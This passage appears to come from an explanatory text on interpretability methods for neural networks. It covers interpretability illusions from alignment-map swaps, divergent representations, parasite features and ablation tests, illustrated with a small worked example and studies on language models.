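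If the correct description is among the 64 candidates, the method never eliminates it, and every candidate left at the end correctly predicts the network's answer for every allowed intervention within the limit, including those that nobody ran. The guarantee does not cover interventions beyond the limit, and several candidates may remain. With image edits and a limit of two changes, the method never needed more than six edits. No method could guarantee fewer, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the guarantee in 53,496 runs where the correct description was among the candidates, and it held in all of them.

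The study's figure of 52% comes from five networks trained on images in which colour always matched size. These networks learned to read colour and scored 100% on new images of the same kind. The intended description, in which they read shape, gave the wrong prediction for 52% of the image edits that make one or two changes.

We can reproduce this figure by counting. There are six single edits and 15 double ones. A network that uses shape and a network that uses colour give different outputs for 12 of these 21 edits if the left and right digits differ in size, and for 10 if they do not. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 11 out of 21, or 52%. The figure measures how often two particular descriptions differ over this list of edits, and a different list could give a different figure. It is not the method's error rate or an estimate of how often interpretations of ordinary networks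 are wrong. The comparable figure is 32% in the paper's main experiment, where the ink varies continuously between green and red and the edits are limited differently.

The guarantee can also fail without warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues built ten networks in which the pointer's bit encodes the pointer's size, but the output depends on the pointer through another route and not through that bit. None of the 64 candidates describes such a network. With image edits alone, the method still predicted the networks' behaviour correctly. When it could also overwrite bits, with a limit of two changes, it finished normally but reached a wrong conclusion every time. Under every candidate, flipping the pointer's bit redirects the network to the other digit, so the method never tests whether it does. In one run, it flipped the bit to examine the left digit, and when the answer did not change, it drew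 a false conclusion about that digit. Running 20 more random interventions exposed 93% of these errors.

These networks have one known unit for each digit, so nobody had to search for an alignment map. Khanzadeh and colleagues note that a network with distributed representations would first need a learned map. The choice of map would then affect the internal interventions but not the image edits. A network that uses colour and one that uses shape can give different answers when a small digit is red, whatever coordinates a researcher uses for their internal states. Only internal interventions can distinguish algorithms that give the same answer to every possible image, such as the two formulas for P, Q and R, and the results of those interventions depend on the map.

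## Can an intervention create an effect the network does not normally produce?

Even a linear alignment map can mislead, because a swap along one direction can combine parts of a network's state that the network keeps separate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap changes the output only if the network's states on the two inputs differ along the chosen direction and movement along it affects the output. A direction with components in two parts of the state can get the difference from one and the effect from the other, even if neither part has both.

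### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

output = 2h₂ + h₃.

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The neuron h₁ reflects the input, but nothing later uses it, so Makelov and colleagues call it "disconnected". They call h₂ "dormant" because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

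Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. If we plot h₁ and h₂ on a plane, the base state is the point (1, 0) and the source state is (5, 0). Swapping along the diagonal, at 45 degrees to both axes, moves the base point until h₁ + h₂ has its source value of 5, at (3, 2). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

| What takes its source value | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
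|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

Judged by the output alone, the diagonal stores x as well as h₃ does. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion".

They found similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small, on the Mary-and-John task described earlier. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that stores the order of the names, first in an MLP layer and then in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The MLP layer reduces 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. Previous research had found that this layer hardly contributes to the task. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the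 right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| Place | Learned direction | Only the part that later components use | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears when the swap leaves out the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and swapping the whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. There, "the part that later components use" means the part read by the three attention heads most responsible for the task. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking any direction with other methods.

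### The argument over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) denied that these directions are illusions. A network's activations vary with its inputs in many directions, and that variation need not be at right angles to the directions a later layer ignores. A good direction may therefore have a large component that the later layer ignores.

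They showed this by applying the test to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the number. The part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ would be an illusion too.

The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, removes the drop and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the drop even larger. Rescaling also gives 5 for the diagonal, whose useful part points the same way. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6. The test therefore cannot distinguish h₃ from the diagonal in this network, with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's conclusion.

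The two sides also disagree about how to describe the network. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with coordinates along the two diagonals, the network computes x − x + x. Two copies of x cancel and a third reaches the output, and the diagonal swap changes one of the cancelling copies. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically just as good for the small example. They doubt that a similar description fits GPT-2, because they expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if strong signals cancelled almost exactly in all those layers. They found such a direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

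Wu and colleagues also criticised the experiments. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right, so they would have concluded that the search had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component which reliably removes about half the preference is still important, since three such components together would change the answer. The criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. That experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so a direction could succeed by matching a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.

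In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of swapping along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state in the same place. They prove that if we divide a state into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. They add up exactly in the small example, where the diagonal swap raises the output by 4, a swap along the other diagonal lowers it by 4, and swapping both neurons leaves it unchanged. Swapping a part can have more effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

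Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such parts. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a learned direction in the last state before the output changed the verdict on a film review three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They found the same pattern across fourteen models. A large effect may therefore come more from the training objective than from the network.

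### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The diagonal swap also puts the network in a state that no input produces, since h₂ is normally 0 for every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this "divergence" in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* and show that it is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. With enough swaps, some state will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

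They also measured divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the changed states differed from normal states by more than normal states differ from one another. Because divergence can be harmless, Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the findings from these methods are wrong.

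Divergence is harmless if the rest of the network ignores it. Swapping h₃ in the small example gives the state (1, 0, 5), which never occurs normally because h₁ and h₃ are always equal. But h₁ has no effect, so this doesn't matter. In general, a change v is harmless for a set of states X if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X,

where ψ is everything the network computes from that layer onwards.

Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, so that the network gives the expected answer by a route it does not normally use. It can also cause a "dormant" change in behaviour, which the tested inputs do not reveal. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that alters an intermediate layer but not the output does not affect claims about the output, but it may invalidate a claim about that layer.

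To keep changed states closer to normal ones, Grant and colleagues add a term called the "counterfactual latent loss" to the training objective. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, it reduced divergence without making the interventions less accurate. In artificial tasks, a version that targets only the directions with causal effects made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present the method as a first step because it reduces harmless divergence as well as pernicious divergence.

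### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a direction can mislead even without a dormant part. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Nothing else in the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves as before and continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". But an alignment map can use a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Swapping values along this direction makes the subject's gender control the verb, as if the model had learned to write "the man is" and "the woman are".

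Real models need no extra neuron, because they already distinguish gender, for example to choose pronouns. Sutter and colleagues call a direction "discriminative" if it separates inputs with some property from inputs without it, and "steering" if moving far enough along it changes the output predictably. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction that has no causal connection to it in the network.

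They prove that a linear map can do this if both directions exist, they are not parallel, and the states are well enough separated. The map takes the difference between two inputs along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a factor k, and moves the state by that amount along the steering direction. The factor must be large enough that swapping between genders changes the verb, but small enough that swapping within a gender does not.

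Suppose the genders are at least 2 apart on the discriminative direction, and subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.2. The intervention multiplies this difference by k and moves the sentence that far along the steering direction. On the steering direction, the verb is singular below −1 and plural above 1, and every sentence starts at −2. Making the verb plural requires a move of more than 3, so 2k must exceed 3. Keeping it singular requires a move of less than 1, so 0.2k must be below 1. Any k between 1.5 and 5 meets both conditions.

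A rotation cannot amplify the difference in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions. In this example, each gender would have to be more than 3 from the midpoint between them, not just 1.

The theorem also seems to require that the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's. No competent English model writes "the woman are", so the gender algorithm fails when a feminine subject is both base and source. The construction does ensure that swaps between genders change the verb as intended and that swaps within a gender leave it unchanged.

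### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender example in pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, swapping one coordinate made the subject's gender control the verb in new sentences, and the effect was stronger than with a rotation alone. The map also worked in Qwen2-1.5b. In GPT2-Medium a rotation did about equally well, so the linear adjustment is not always necessary.

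The other experiment tests a feature that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, and a benchmark had suggested that it stores whether to carry. If so, giving the model the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 while it adds 27 and 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Researchers using rotations had not found a direction that did this reliably, but the new map succeeded.

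Several results suggest that the discovered feature is parasitic:

- Sutter and colleagues moved the model's state around the plane of the two adjusted coordinates and recorded its answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the different changes to the answer were separated along the other. The gender task gave the same pattern. For genuine agreement between subjects and verbs in pythia-1b, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
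- The same kind of map could use the carry signal to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Nobody supposes that the model normally carries a 7.
- The model's accuracy was 99.1% normally and 98.8% after they removed the discovered plane. Removing random planes gave an average of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials.

The 0.3-point fall is larger than the variation between random planes, but it is far too small if the model needs the plane whenever it carries. Sutter and colleagues add that networks can compensate for missing parts, so the small fall is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not use the plane. Llama may also have a real carry variable in a non-linear form that this map missed.

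### Staying within normal states

A stricter definition could count a change as an intervention only if the network can normally reach the resulting state. This would exclude the diagonal swap. The restriction is reasonable because a network's behavior in states it cannot normally reach may reveal little about how it normally works. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) follows this approach by fitting a curved surface to a network's normal activations and changing activations only along that surface.

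Other researchers check after intervening whether the changed activations are still normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between changed and unchanged activations was above 0.99 for all its interventions, where 1 means they point the same way. But activations from different normal inputs mostly had similarities of at least 0.997 with one another, so a high similarity is weak evidence that a changed activation is normal.

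Measures of distance can also miss the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt and respond only when an intervention pushes a later state beyond its normal range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions depended on them, then tested whether distance from normal states could identify those interventions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two common measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, and never above 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal states than the other successful ones.

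The requirement would also exclude good interventions. It would rule out swapping h₃, because h₁ and h₃ are normally equal. Much of the reason to intervene is to separate causes from correlates by producing combinations of values that rarely or never occur on their own. In the earlier A → B model, where B normally follows A, do(B = 5) produces pairs of values that are extremely unlikely without intervention.

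### Using only active pathways

Another possible requirement is that a change must work through pathways the network normally uses. This requirement fits the complaint about the diagonal swap more closely, and it allows the swap of h₃. To test it, Liu and Chen rerun each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within its normal range for that answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears.

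The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons in the planted pathway left their normal ranges. The test is designed to detect something close to this, so Liu and Chen treat these scores as an upper bound. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A more elaborate version of the test improved some of these results but was not reliable.

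Liu and Chen also found that distributed alignment search relies on hidden pathways when they exist. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successful interventions depended mainly on the planted pathways, when those pathways involved neurons outside their normal ranges. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. The figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when Liu and Chen forced the search to avoid the directions that carry the real signal. So the danger is clear in models with planted pathways, but there is less evidence that it is common in ordinary models.

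The main weakness of this requirement is that parasite features can satisfy it. The direction that controls verbs is active whenever the model writes a verb, even though the model doesn't normally connect it to gender. What counts as normal also depends on the choice of inputs, since a pathway that is inactive on one set of prompts may be essential on another. Some researchers also want to know about dormant pathways, and Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as an interesting discovery about the network's structure.

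Comparing a partial swap with a swap of the whole state would detect the problem in the gender example. Replacing everything the model stores at "woman" with what it stores at "man" should leave the verb singular, because both subjects are singular. The comparison is harder to apply to carrying, because swapping in the whole state from 18 + 11 should push the answer towards 29, whereas the algorithm predicts 81. Tanyel and Ayvaz assume that the intended answer is the source's own, which is not true in the carrying example.

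### Showing necessity as well as sufficiency

A swap shows only that a feature is sufficient for a behaviour, so a stricter standard could also require evidence, usually from removing the feature, that normal behaviour depends on it. Joshi and colleagues note that others in the field have already called for testing both. The carry feature shows why this is useful, since it passed the swap test but the ablation gave evidence against it.

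But ablation is also an intervention and can create its own effect. If we remove the diagonal direction from the small network by setting that component to zero, an input of 1 gives the state (½, −½, 1) instead of (1, 0, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The diagonal now seems necessary as well as sufficient, because removing it activates the dormant neuron. If we instead set both h₁ and h₂ to zero, the output stays at 1. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the whole plane that contained both the discriminative and the steering directions.

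The requirement can also reject genuine features, because removing a part that the network normally uses may make no difference if the network has a backup. It can accept parasitic features too, because the network may need both halves of one for other purposes. For example, removing the directions for gender and number would probably damage pronouns and verbs, but that would not show that gender controls verbs. Ablation also cannot test the gender algorithm directly, since the model never follows it.

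A more direct test is to change only the discriminative part and check whether the output changes. Swapping h₃ alone changes the output, but swapping h₁ alone does not. In a language model, a researcher could move the state along the gender direction and check whether the verb changes. This test seems the best response to parasite features, but the researcher must choose which directions to treat as separate parts. In the coordinates where the small network computes x − x + x, the diagonal is a single part that varies with the input and affects the output, so it would pass the test.
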